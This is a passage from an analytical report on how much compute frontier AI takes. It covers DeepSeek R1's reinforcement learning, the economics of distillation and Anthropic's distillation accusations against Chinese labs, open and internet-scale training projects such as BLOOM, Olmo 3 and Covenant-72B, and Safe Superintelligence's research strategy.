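R1's main advance was a cheap way to teach a model to reason. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, describe how they first trained a version called R1-Zero without any human-written solutions. They gave V3's base model a mathematics or programming problem and had it write 16 answers. A program then checked each one, comparing the final number with the known solution or running the code against tests. Training made the better answers more likely and the worse ones less likely, in proportion to this quantity:

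advantage = (the answer's reward − the group's average reward) ÷ the group's standard deviation

Suppose correct answers earn 1, wrong answers earn 0, and 4 of the 16 answers are correct. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all 16 are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

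The older standard method needs a second model, usually about the same size, to predict how well each partial answer will turn out. Comparing answers within a group removes the need for this model, which saves memory and compute. Checking answers with simple rules also avoids training a grader model, and the rules are harder to exploit than a grader model would be.

R1-Zero's score on AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition for high school students, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent over 10,400 training steps. At each step the model wrote about 16 answers to each of 32 problems, for a total of about 5.3 million answers. R1 needed several more training stages, partly because R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese. DeepSeek put the chip time for all of this at $294,000, about 5 percent of the cost of training V3. That figure again leaves out the cost of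 experiments.

The method worked much less well on tasks whose answers were slow to check. Testing a change to a large software project is slow, so the team did little reinforcement learning on such tasks, and R1 was only slightly better at them than V3. By 2026 these were the tasks that customers cared about most. Guo and colleagues concluded that a strong base model needs hard questions, a reliable way of checking answers and enough compute for the training. A small lab can supply the questions and the checking, but long coding tasks use much more compute than competition problems.

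Epoch AI estimates that R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP in total, compared with a speculative 4 × 10^25 for OpenAI's o1. If so, DeepSeek came close to o1 on some benchmarks with a tenth of the compute. DeepSeek also had the advantage of knowing that training a model to reason at length would work, because OpenAI had previewed o1 four months before R1 came out.

These savings narrow the gap only if richer labs can't use them too. DeepSeek published its methods, so a departing group and the consolidated entity could both use them for free. A lab with ten times as many chips can apply them to a run ten times as large.

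### The models of 2026

Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) write in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that nobody used DeepSeek's R1 for economically valuable work, but that Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Z.ai's GLM-5.3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks that have made Anthropic so much money. The change since early 2025 is real, although "nobody" is surely an exaggeration and their evidence comes mostly from benchmarks.

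Moonshot released Kimi K2 in July 2025. The model has a trillion parameters, 32 billion of them active, and was trained on 15.5 trillion tokens using about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, slightly less than DeepSeek's V3. Moonshot released K3 on July 16, 2026, and claimed world-class performance on several benchmarks. K3's results vary widely between coding tests, as the comparison with Mistral's Large 4 showed.

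MiniMax has focused on small, cheap models for coding agents. Its M2, released in October 2025, has 230 billion parameters but uses only 10 billion for each token. M2.5 followed in February 2026. DeepSeek's V4 also competes mainly on price. Fortune (2026) lists its output at $0.87 per million tokens, against $4.40 for Z.ai's GLM-5.2, $15 for Moonshot's K3 and $50 for Anthropic's Claude Fable. K3's output costs about seventeen times as much as V4's, which suggests that Moonshot needs more compute to run it, or that customers will pay more for a stronger model.

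Moonshot's investors include Alibaba and Tencent. In May 2026 it raised $2 billion at a valuation of more than $20 billion, matching the amount Thinking Machines raised in its first round. Its annual revenue was over $200 million by then. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* puts the AI revenue of the six leading Chinese firms at about 10 percent of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined. The gap in compute spending is similar, and the two gaps probably sustain each other, since revenue pays for chips.

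Cloutier and colleagues describe a cycle in which a frontier lab jumps ahead with a new kind of model, then others work out what it did and copy it, faster each time. They expect distillation to speed up the copying.

### How distillation works

To distill a stronger model, a lab first collects a large set of prompts that cover the skills it wants its own model to learn. The stronger model, called the teacher, answers them, ideally writing out its reasoning. The lab throws away answers that are wrong or hard to read, then trains its own model, called the student, to reproduce the rest token by token.

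In the strict sense, distillation also trains the student on the probability the teacher assigned to every possible next token. This normally requires the teacher's weights. Companies that sell access to closed models usually return only text, so their rivals have to use the looser form of distillation, which trains only on that text.

Distillation can teach a model things it couldn't easily learn by trial and error. A weak model may write 16 wrong answers to a hard problem and learn nothing from them, while a stronger model's solution shows it every step. DeepSeek compared the two approaches on a 32-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family. The model scored 47 percent on AIME after reinforcement learning alone and 72.6 percent after distillation from R1.

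The 32-billion-parameter student was trained on about 800,000 examples averaging 5,355 tokens, or 4.3 billion tokens in total. One pass through them takes about 8 × 10^20 operations, which would cost at most $2,300 on rented H100s.

The table shows results for four sizes of student. Epoch AI compiled the benchmark scores. MATH is a set of competition problems, and GPQA tests science. The compute column applies the usual rule to the 18 trillion tokens Alibaba reported for Qwen2.5 and, for R1, to V3's own figures.

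| Model | Active parameters | Pretraining FLOP | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 3.3 × 10^24 | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen 32B student | 32 billion | 3.5 × 10^24 | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen 14B student | 14 billion | 1.5 × 10^24 | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen 7B student | 7 billion | 0.8 × 10^24 | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen 1.5B student | 1.5 billion | 0.2 × 10^24 | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

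The $2,300 looks less impressive beside the figures in the compute column. Alibaba had already used about as much compute to pretrain the largest student as DeepSeek had used to pretrain the teacher. Distillation added reasoning skill to that student very cheaply, but only after someone had trained a good base model.

The smaller students saved more compute. The 7-billion-parameter model used less than a quarter of R1's pretraining compute and kept 95 percent of R1's score on MATH, but only about 70 percent of its scores on AIME and GPQA. The smallest student did respectably on MATH but scored only nine points above random guessing on GPQA, a four-choice test.

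MATH scores overstate the small students' general ability for two reasons. The two smallest started from versions of Qwen that Alibaba had already trained further on mathematics. Mathematics and code also made up 92 percent of the tokens in the distillation data. Only about 1 percent of the examples came from science and related subjects, which may partly explain the weaker results on GPQA.

### The accusations against the Chinese labs

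Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of secretly distilling Claude. Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. The prompts focused on coding, using software tools and reasoning. Some of DeepSeek's prompts asked Claude to grade answers, so Claude could replace the program that checks answers in reinforcement learning. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within a day.

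The dispute grew after K3 came out. Michael Kratsios, a White House technology official, said Moonshot had distilled Claude Fable 5 on a large scale to make K3 (Chow, *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*, 2026). The American government also accused Moonshot of using banned Nvidia chips (OECD, *US Accuses China's Moonshot AI of Stealing Anthropic Model*, 2026).

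China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the distillation claims and said the practice is widespread in both countries, according to CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*. The second point is partly fair. Thinking Machines trained Inkling on examples from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, but that was an open-weight model, whereas Anthropic says the Chinese labs used false accounts and broke its terms. Researchers interviewed for *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) said there was no evidence that K3 came from distillation, and some pointed to its technical innovations.

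Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) gives larger numbers. It attributes over 23 million exchanges between May and July to Moonshot, and over 12.1 million in two weeks of July to DeepSeek. It describes the campaigns as aimed at Anthropic's Opus models and mentions only one distillation case involving a Fable or Mythos-class model. Some of Moonshot's exchanges must have come too late to affect K3. The report is therefore much stronger evidence that Moonshot distilled Claude than that K3 depends on Fable 5.

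Anthropic is in the best position to count the traffic, since it runs the service. But it competes with these labs and campaigns for export controls, and outsiders can't check how it linked the traffic to them. The counts also don't show how much the data helped the labs.

Epoch AI assumes, following a suggestion by the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, that each exchange was about 10,000 tokens long. The February figures then amount to roughly 130 billion tokens for MiniMax, 34 billion for Moonshot and 1.5 billion for DeepSeek. Lambert thinks 100 billion tokens could meaningfully improve a model's post-training. DeepSeek's 1.5 billion is about a third of what it used to distill R1 into Qwen. Unless the grading tasks were unusually valuable, that campaign can't explain much of DeepSeek's ability.

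Distillation can't easily explain R1 either, because OpenAI hid o1's full reasoning from users and R1-Zero learned to reason from problems with checkable answers. Guo and colleagues at DeepSeek do acknowledge some indirect help from OpenAI's models, which had generated many answers on the web pages in V3's training data. They write that DeepSeek didn't include these answers on purpose.

### How much compute distillation saves

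Epoch AI tentatively concludes that distillation can give a lab with little compute several times more capability from its training compute, but probably not ten times more. The savings can be much larger on single benchmarks. The distilled Qwen models reached a given MATH score with a hundredth or less of the pretraining compute that other models needed. Savings across a wide range of tasks are harder to measure. Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks with a sixth of the training tokens, but distillation was only one part of its training, so the whole saving can't be attributed to it.

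OpenAI's "mini" models also give a rough idea of how much distillation can shrink a model. Judging by their speed, they may have several times fewer parameters than the models they were distilled from, yet people preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56 percent of the time. But the small models do noticeably worse on questions that depend on remembering facts, and Epoch AI would be surprised if a model a hundred times smaller than the one it was distilled from kept the same breadth.

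A lab also can't use distillation to skip reinforcement learning. A student model trained only on another model's solutions hasn't practiced recovering from its own mistakes, which matters a lot in a coding task with hundreds of steps. Lambert argues that strong reasoning across many settings usually takes large-scale reinforcement learning. The lab still has to build the training tasks and pay for the compute to run them.

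Distillation data is cheap as long as the teacher model's outputs are for sale. At Fable's output price of $50 per million tokens, the 4.3 billion tokens that DeepSeek used would cost about $215,000, and 100 billion would cost $5 million. A departing group with $1 billion could easily afford either, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms forbid customers to use outputs to build competing models.

The company that owns the teacher model can also make distillation harder. After the February campaigns, Anthropic tightened its checks on the kinds of accounts most often misused, and it was developing ways to make Claude's outputs less useful for training. It doesn't sell Claude in China, but the accounts still got through. Keeping a model off the general market seems to work better, since Anthropic reported no distillation attempts against Mythos 5, which the public can't use. After a merger, a single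 body could withhold every leading model this way.

### What the fifty researchers would lack

Money would not be the main difference in the first year. The fifty might have $1 billion for compute, which is more than MiniMax and Z.ai together spent in 2025, even at the full-year rates calculated above. A tenth of that $1 billion would pay for ten to twenty final runs of V3's size.

However, they would have far fewer people. *DeepSeek-R1* lists 18 core contributors, few enough for a group of fifty, but also well over a hundred others, many of whom built the base model, data and training software that the core team relied on. DeepSeek can also employ more people for the same money. Epoch AI estimates that junior researchers there earn $100,000 to $200,000 a year, compared with about $350,000 at OpenAI and Anthropic.

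DeepSeek's efficiency also took time to develop. It had already tested V3's mixture-of-experts design and compressed attention cache in V2, released in May 2024. It then used V2.5 to write tests for R1's programming problems and V3 to judge answers that simple rules couldn't check. A new group has no earlier models of its own to use this way, but open-weight models can serve much of the same purpose, as they did for Thinking Machines.

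The Chinese labs have also had patient backers. High-Flyer funds DeepSeek from its own business, large technology companies have invested in Moonshot, and MiniMax and Z.ai have sold shares to the public. The Chinese government supports the labs too, and defended Moonshot within days of the American accusation. Researchers who walked out of a merger ordered by their own government could hardly expect similar help from it.

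The fifty would start with much more knowledge than DeepSeek had. DeepSeek had to work out for itself how to build a reasoning model, and it did so within months of seeing o1. People who had trained the leading lab's models would already know how to solve many such problems and which approaches had failed. But that knowledge doesn't seem to guarantee a more efficient model. Thinking Machines used more than three times V3's compute for Inkling, which still trailed the best Chinese models of its day.

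The Chinese labs are least useful as evidence about a group with no chips. DeepSeek had High-Flyer's A100s from before the export controls and could buy H800s legally until the United States tightened the rules in October 2023. Since then, Chinese labs have also been able to rent chips through the cloud, and some may have used smuggled ones. V3's final training run used 2,048 H800s, few by the standards of the leading labs, but DeepSeek could keep them running together for two months and had others for experiments.

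## Open collaborations and training on scattered computers

The labs described so far all had investors or a parent company to pay for their clusters. Other groups have trained language models on borrowed chips, or on computers spread across many sites. Their results give some idea of what a departing group could do if nobody would sell it large amounts of compute.

### GPT-NeoX-20B and BLOOM

EleutherAI began in July 2020 as a group of volunteers on the chat service Discord who wanted to build an open version of GPT-3. CoreWeave, then a small cloud company, lent them 96 of Nvidia's A100 chips, and in February 2022 they released GPT-NeoX-20B. They trained the 20-billion-parameter model on about 472 billion tokens, using roughly 5.8 × 10^22 FLOP, a fifth of GPT-3's total. On standard tests it scored between the two largest versions of GPT-3. When it was released, GPT-3 was nearly two years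 old, and DeepMind had already announced Gopher, which took almost nine times as much compute as EleutherAI's model.

BLOOM was a much larger effort. More than a thousand researchers took part in the project, called BigScience, and the model-hosting company Hugging Face coordinated it. The French government gave them computing time worth about €3 million on Jean Zay, a public supercomputer near Paris. They trained the 176-billion-parameter model on 366 billion tokens, using 384 A100s for three and a half months, and released it in July 2022.

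That took about 3.9 × 10^23 FLOP, a quarter more than GPT-3, yet Stanford researchers found that BLOOM trailed the original GPT-3 on English tests. One reason is that less than a third of the training text was in English, because BigScience wanted a model for 46 languages. Inexperience probably mattered too, since hardly anyone outside a few companies had trained a model of this size.

The largest known training run of BLOOM's day, Google's PaLM from April 2022, took between six and seven times as much compute as BLOOM. The compute used in the largest known run has since grown two hundredfold, and donated compute hasn't kept up.

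### Olmo 3

The best-known successor to these projects is Olmo, from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a Seattle nonprofit with about 200 staff. Olmo is fully open, which means Ai2 publishes the training data, code and intermediate versions as well as the final weights.

In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) describe pretraining a 32-billion-parameter model on 5.5 trillion tokens. By the usual rule, this took 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of DeepSeek-V3's compute and about 1/470 of Grok 4's. The team had a cluster of 1,024 H100s and took 56 days from the start of training to the evaluation of the finished reasoning model. Renting the cluster for that long at $2 per chip-hour would cost $2.75 million. Post-training took nine of those days, partly because the team ran each stage several times to find good settings.

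Ai2 worked out most of the recipe on models with 7 billion parameters or fewer. The largest experiments for choosing benchmarks and data trained models with a billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, using about 1/1,800 of the final run's compute. Models this small do no better than chance on many math and coding tests, so their scores can't be used to tell which training data is better. The team instead measured the probability a model assigned to the correct answer, which starts to rise well before the model can produce that answer. A group with few chips could use the same method to test many ideas.

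Ai2's *Open by design* (2026) estimates that exploratory work can take 82 percent of a training effort. If that held for Olmo 3, the whole project would have cost about $15 million. The final run's share would be 18 percent, within the range Denain and Wu found at commercial labs.

After the first release, Ai2 continued the reinforcement learning on 224 chips for another 21 days, which would cost about $226,000 at the same price. The table compares the resulting model, Olmo 3.1 Think, with Alibaba's Qwen3 model of the same size and with K2-V2, a larger fully open model from the LLM360 project. Ai2 measured all the scores itself.

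| Test | Olmo 3.1 Think (32B) | Qwen3 (32B) | K2-V2 (70B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 78.1% | 70.9% | 70.3% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 83.3% | 90.2% | 78.4% |
| GPQA (science) | 57.5% | 67.3% | 64.0% |
| MMLU (academic knowledge) | 86.4% | 88.8% | 88.4% |

Olmo 3 came close to Qwen3 with far less training data, although Ai2 had distilled part of its post-training recipe from other labs' open and closed models, as Interconnects' *Olmo 3* explains. It was much further from the frontier, scoring 14 points lower on GPQA than DeepSeek had reported for R1 ten months before Olmo 3 came out, and 30 points lower than OpenAI reported for o3.

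Nathan Lambert, who worked on Olmo's post-training until he left Ai2 in 2026, writes in Interconnects' *Farewell Ai2* that Olmo is obviously far from the frontier, even compared with models of similar size. He thinks the gap between openly available post-training methods and those of the leading labs is about as large as it has ever been, and is growing.

### Who pays for Olmo

Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen started Ai2 in 2014, and most of its money has come from him, his estate and a $3.1 billion foundation created under his instructions. In 2025 it won a five-year project to build open models for science. The U.S. National Science Foundation says it is contributing $75 million and Nvidia $77 million. The project's first cluster came online in May 2026. At its compute spending rate in the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic would spend the combined $152 million in about a day and a half.

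Ali Farhadi resigned as Ai2's chief executive in March 2026 because he wanted to work on the largest models. Board chair Bill Hilf told GeekWire that it is "really hard to do extreme-scale model work inside of a nonprofit", and that the board had to consider whether trying to keep pace was the best use of charitable money. The Allen foundation prefers applied AI to expensive frontier research, according to The Decoder.

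GeekWire reported that Farhadi and Hanna Hajishirzi, who had led Olmo, then joined Suleyman's group at Microsoft. Ai2 had already published nearly everything they knew about training Olmo, but Microsoft evidently still thought they were worth hiring, as it had with Inflection's staff.

Ai2 has kept releasing models without them. Its *Introducing Olmicro* presents five models released on November 30, 2026, with between 275 million and 2.7 billion parameters. Training the largest takes about a week on 128 Nvidia B300 chips, or about 8.5 × 10^22 FLOP, which is more than EleutherAI used for GPT-NeoX-20B. Ai2 is also still working on large models. Its new training software can handle mixture-of-experts models with around a trillion parameters and will support the next generation of Olmo, according to *Introducing Olmo-core 3* (Wiggers, 2026).

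### How training over the internet works

Ai2 still had a cluster. Some groups have tried to do without one by connecting chips at many sites through the ordinary internet.

In a normal cluster, groups of chips each process different text. After every batch, they combine the parameter changes they have computed so that they all continue with the same model. Fast cables inside the data center make this practical. At 60 megabits a second, a typical home upload speed, exchanging these changes for a model of DeepSeek-V3's size would take about eight days per batch. The full training would take 5,000 years, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025).

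The main solution is to exchange changes less often. In DiLoCo, a method Google DeepMind researchers published in 2023, each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps, then sends the others the total change. The sites average these changes, apply the result to the shared model and start the next round from there. The researchers found that sites could take up to 500 steps between exchanges with only a small loss of quality.

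The sites can also compress what they send. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, did this for a 72-billion-parameter model. Their software divides most of the parameters into blocks of 4,096 and sends only the 64 largest changes in each block. Each change takes 2 bits, plus 12 bits to record its position:

uncompressed block: 4,096 × 32 bits = 131,072 bits

compressed block: 64 × (2 + 12) bits = 896 bits

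This makes each update about 146 times smaller, roughly 2 gigabytes for the full model instead of 288. Each site saves the changes it didn't send and adds most of them to the next update, so small but steady changes eventually get sent.

Lidin and colleagues report that each site trained for 20 minutes and then paused for an average of 70 seconds to exchange updates, which kept the chips busy 94.5 percent of the time. They assume connections of at most 110 megabits a second for uploads and 500 for downloads. Those speeds are hard to reconcile with 70-second pauses, because uploading a 2-gigabyte update would take more than two minutes and downloading the updates of 19 other sites would take about ten. Perhaps the limits apply to each of a site's eight chips. Even with twelve-minute pauses, the chips would have been busy about 60 percent of the time, so the method would still work.

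Anyone with suitable hardware could join this run and earn rewards through a blockchain, so the organizers needed protection against faulty or dishonest contributions. A program tested a sample of participants' updates on small amounts of text to see whether they improved the model. It also checked whether each update helped more on the text assigned to that participant than on other text, which made it harder to copy someone else's work.

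Reinforcement learning suits scattered computers better than pretraining because much of the work is generating attempts at tasks. Each site needs a recent copy of the model, but it can use the same copy for several training steps, and it sends back only text. For INTELLECT-2, the startup Prime Intellect collected attempts from more than 800 machines and used them to train a 32-billion-parameter model that Alibaba had already published.

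### The largest runs so far

The table compares three models pretrained over the internet with two trained in ordinary clusters. Lidin and colleagues tested all five the same way on MMLU, an academic knowledge test on which random guessing scores 25 percent. The compute figures are estimates from the usual rule, based on each model's number of parameters and training tokens.

| Model | Trained | Parameters | Tokens | FLOP | Grok 4's compute as a multiple | MMLU |
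|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | over the internet | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^22 | 8,300 | 32.7% |
| Consilience | over the internet | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10^23 | 1,700 | 24.2% |
| Covenant-72B | over the internet | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 | 1,050 | 67.1% |
| LLM360 K2 | in a cluster | 65 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.5 × 10^23 | 900 | 65.5% |
| Llama 2 70B | in a cluster | 70 billion | 2 trillion | 8.4 × 10^23 | 600 | 65.6% |

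Covenant-72B, from March 2026, was the largest training run on scattered computers at the time. It did slightly better on MMLU than Meta's Llama 2, which was trained on nearly twice as many tokens, but worse on several tests of everyday reasoning. Llama 2 was 32 months old by then and had never been close to GPT-4 in capability.

The slow connections explain little of this lag. Olmo 3 took only about twice as much compute as Covenant-72B, yet the finished Olmo 3.1 scored 86 percent on MMLU, against 67 percent for Covenant's chat version. Ai2 had better data and trained its model to reason at length, while Covenant's team left reasoning examples out of its post-training. Epoch AI also found that INTELLECT-1 performed about as well as a conventionally trained model from the same period that used a similar amount of compute.

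The bigger limitation is how few chips these projects attract. Each participant in Covenant-72B had to provide at least eight of Nvidia's expensive B200 data-center chips. An average of 17 participants contributed at any time, so the run used about 135 chips at once. At the H100 rental prices used earlier, a run of this size would cost between $0.7 million and $1.3 million. The fifty researchers could easily afford that, and a rented cluster would be much simpler to use than scattered computers.

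### How far the method can scale

Epoch AI finds that the compute used in the largest training runs over the internet grew about twentyfold a year between 2020 and 2025, compared with fivefold for frontier models. If both trends continued, internet training would catch up in about five and a half years. But the latest evidence suggests slower growth. Covenant-72B used eight times as much compute as INTELLECT-1, which came out about 16 months earlier, and that is growth of only about fivefold a year. At that rate the gap would stay the same, though two runs are too few to establish a trend.

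Epoch AI estimated how many chips such a network could gather by looking at other projects that pool computers. Folding@home, in which volunteers simulated how proteins move, reached 2.4 × 10^18 operations a second at its peak. A hundred days at that speed would give about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, enough to repeat GPT-4's training. Bitcoin miners, who earn money for taking part, have about $30 billion of equipment. That much money spent on AI chips and the buildings to house them could support a training run of about 3 × 10^27 FLOP, six times Grok 4's.

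From these comparisons, Epoch AI concludes that today's networks could grow between 30-fold and 3,000-fold. The Bitcoin figure seems very optimistic for AI training, because Bitcoin miners can work almost independently and the network pays them automatically in a currency they can sell. A training network needs buyers for its model, or investors who expect it to find buyers.

Model quality also falls as the number of sites grows. Under DiLoCo, going from one site to eight reduces quality roughly as much as losing a third of the training compute. By a simple extrapolation, Epoch AI estimates that a network of 10,000 sites would need about six times as much compute as a single cluster to train an equally good model. Matching Grok 4's total compute in the time Covenant-72B took would require about 18,000 participants the size of Covenant-72B's, and matching Grok 4's quality with the same recipe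 would require more than 100,000.

Epoch AI thinks the engineering problems are solvable but doesn't expect training over the internet to reach frontier scale this decade. The labs with the most compute can also use the same ideas to connect their own sites. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* describes a possible ten-gigawatt training run across a dozen data centers thousands of kilometers apart. A single organization would own or rent many such sites, with far better connections between them than between volunteers' computers.

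### Starting from published weights

A group can avoid pretraining by downloading an open-weight model and training it further. This is much cheaper than the approaches above, whether the group uses one cluster or several.

Covenant-72B shows roughly what the simplest version costs. In 2026 its developers turned the pretrained model into a chatbot by training it on another 14.8 billion tokens of conversations, code and mathematics. That took about 6.4 × 10^21 FLOP, 1/74 of the pretraining compute, and would cost between $9,000 and $18,000 on rented H100s. The chatbot followed instructions better than the chat versions of Llama 2 and K2, but was worse than K2's at grade-school mathematics. Because the pretrained weights are public, anyone could repeat this step with different data.

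Reinforcement learning costs more. Prime Intellect made INTELLECT-3, released in November 2025, by further training Z.ai's 106-billion-parameter GLM-4.5-Air on 512 Nvidia H200 chips for about two months. At H100 prices, that comes to between $1.1 million and $2.2 million. Prime Intellect was known for training models over the internet, but it ran this project in a single cluster.

Someone who starts with Mistral's Large 4 avoids a pretraining run that would cost perhaps $28 million to $56 million, along with the experiments and data preparation behind it. The time saved might matter even more to the fifty researchers, because they could start post-training in their first weeks, while Thinking Machines took seventeen months to release its own model.

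But they would have to accept someone else's pretraining choices. They couldn't easily change the model's basic design, and any large gaps in its knowledge would be expensive to fill. They would also need enough chips to run a model with a trillion parameters, though that takes far fewer than training one from scratch.

They would also depend on companies with large clusters. The strongest open weights of 2026 came from Moonshot, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Mistral, which all trained their models on chips they owned or rented and could stop publishing the weights. Epoch AI gives several examples of companies changing their minds about openness. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, published an essay arguing for open models in 2024, but by early 2026 Meta was reportedly preparing to keep its next model closed. It then said it would eventually release open versions. Alibaba also seemed to be moving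 toward closed models, while Baidu moved toward open ones after DeepSeek's success with R1.

If companies stopped releasing weights, perhaps because of a merger, the fifty could keep using the models they had already downloaded. Those models would get older each year, and the best fully open replacements would probably come from groups with budgets like Ai2's.

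## Safe Superintelligence and the search for methods that need less compute

A departing group that can't get a large cluster could look for a method that gets far more out of each chip. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, has built Safe Superintelligence (SSI) on roughly this hope. He founded it in June 2024 with Daniel Levy, another former OpenAI researcher, and Daniel Gross, an investor. They said they would make one product, a safe superintelligence, and release nothing before it. SSI is about the size of the group imagined earlier, with about 50 employees according to FutureSearch's *When Will Safe Superintelligence Release a Model?* (2026).

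### Sutskever's argument

Sutskever explained his reasoning in a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said AI researchers tried many ideas from about 2012 to 2020. From 2020 to 2025, companies mostly scaled up one method, pretraining, because they could be confident that more data and chips would produce a better model. He thinks another hundredfold increase in scale would help but wouldn't transform what models can do, so new ideas matter more again.

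Sutskever considers generalization, which is how well a learner copes with situations it hasn't met before, the most basic problem. A teenager can learn to drive in about ten hours. Evolution may explain some of that, since our ancestors needed good eyesight and coordination. But it can't have prepared anyone for programming, which people also learn from far fewer examples than models need. Sutskever infers that people have a better way of learning and that machines could probably have it too. He has ideas about how it works but told Patel he couldn't discuss them.

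Testing a new method may not take many chips. In 2012, Sutskever and two colleagues used two GPUs to train AlexNet, the image-recognition network that set off the current wave of AI. No experiment in the 2017 Google paper that introduced the transformer used more than 64 GPUs, which Sutskever compares to about two of today's.

He also argued that SSI was less short of compute than it looked. It had raised $3 billion by then, far less than its rivals, but large labs spend much of their compute on serving users and much of their researchers' time on product features.

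This argument is only partly convincing. OpenAI used about half of its compute for serving in 2025, which left roughly 870,000 H100-equivalents for research and training at the end of the year. If SSI had spent its entire $3 billion on renting H100s for two years, at $1.50 to $3.00 an hour each, it would have had between 57,000 and 114,000. Leaving out serving halves the gap, but OpenAI would still have had eight to fifteen times as much compute for research and training.

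Patel raised the same problem, saying that OpenAI reportedly spent $5 billion to $6 billion a year on experiments alone. Sutskever replied that large labs divide their research compute among many projects and kinds of data. This is a better argument, because if OpenAI split its research evenly among ten projects, each would get about as much compute as SSI could have given to a single project.

Patel's other objection, which is harder to answer, is that a lab with fifty promising ideas and few chips may not be able to tell which one is the next transformer. Researchers adopted the transformer because it kept working as they gave it more compute. Sutskever agreed with this account but said SSI had enough compute to convince itself and others that its approach was right. He also accepted that more compute helps a lab build the best possible system, especially when every lab uses the same approach.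 His claim is therefore mainly about discovering a method, which may take few chips, and much less about building a frontier model with it.

### SSI's chips and results

SSI raised its first $1 billion in September 2024. In April 2025 it raised another $2 billion at a valuation of $32 billion, and Google Cloud became its main supplier of compute, providing Google's TPU chips, according to FutureSearch. Meta then tried to buy SSI, but Sutskever refused. Gross left for Meta, but nobody else from SSI went with him. So SSI has kept its team together better than Thinking Machines, which lost at least three co-founders before its first model.

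On July 27, 2026, Nvidia (2026) announced that it had invested in SSI and would give it access to Vera Rubin systems, increasing SSI's compute about tenfold. Nvidia didn't publish the amount, but press reports put it at about $5 billion, which would bring SSI's total funding to $8 billion. Nvidia said it invested after SSI gave it rare access to its research. The investment is encouraging for SSI, but it is weak evidence about the quality of that research because Nvidia sells the chips SSI will need. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) suggests that SSI will probably repay the investment by buying those chips.

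The same article reported a claim by Gavin Baker, whose investment fund has a stake in SSI, that the company was about to launch its first language model. That was in late August, and no model had appeared by November 25. SSI hasn't published a paper or shown a demonstration either, according to FutureSearch (2026).

SSI promised this silence from the start, so we can infer little from it. SSI's decision to expand is more informative. "We have research that is worthy of scaling up," Sutskever said when Nvidia announced the deal. Even a lab founded to find new ideas wanted ten times as much compute once it had one it believed in. That fits what he told Patel about building the best system, and it suggests that a departing group with a good idea may still need a big cluster.

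FutureSearch's median forecast is that SSI will have a quarter of a gigawatt of computing capacity by the end of 2028. At Epoch AI's figure of $38 billion per gigawatt, that capacity would cost about $9.5 billion to build. This is more than SSI has raised, so the company will presumably rent much of it. FutureSearch is less sure when SSI might reach the frontier, and its published median dates range from early 2029 to April 2031. It would count an unreleased model if reporting and independent experts credibly established that the model was good enough.

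Two other well-known researchers have recently founded labs around different methods. David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on AlphaGo, started Ineffable Intelligence, which concentrates on reinforcement learning. The company raised $1.1 billion in its first round in April 2026, according to FutureSearch, and agreed to use what the company calls one of the largest clusters of Google Cloud's new Vera Rubin machines. Like SSI, it combines an unusual approach with a large order for ordinary AI chips. Yann LeCun left his job as Meta's chief AI scientist to build models that reason about the real world at his new company, AMI Labs, Axios reports. FutureSearch expects both labs to reach the frontier much later than SSI, with median forecasts of October 2036 for Ineffable and June 2039 for AMI Labs, though forecasts that far ahead are close to guesses.

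### How much compute past innovations took

Sutskever chose his own examples, so a broader count is a better test. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, examined 36 pretraining innovations. He compiled them from the methods that developers reported using in the technical reports on Meta's Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3, and the earlier models they build on.

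For each method, Barnett estimated the total number of operations used to train every model in the paper that introduced it, including models trained only for comparison. He also recorded the combined speed of the chips, because some methods take few operations but need many chips at once. Nine of the 36 methods used a negligible number of operations. These include software that produces mathematically identical results faster, so its inventors needed only short runs to test it.

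The table gives six of his examples. The last two columns convert his figures into H100s, and the time on one chip assumes the chip runs at 30 percent of its full speed.

| Innovation | Purpose | Operations in the experiments | Time on one H100 | Full speed of the hardware used, in H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding (2016) | splits text into tokens | 9 × 10^18 | 8 hours | 0.02 |
| Transformer (2017) | basic design of language models | 4 × 10^19 | 37 hours | 0.09 |
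| AdamW (2018) | adjusts parameters during training | 1.8 × 10^19 | 16 hours | not given |
| RMSNorm (2019) | keeps training stable | 1.4 × 10^20 | 5 days | 0.15 |
| ZeRO (2020) | spreads training over many chips | negligible | – | 51 |
| FlashAttention (2022) | speeds up part of the transformer | 6.2 × 10^20 | 24 days | 2.6 |

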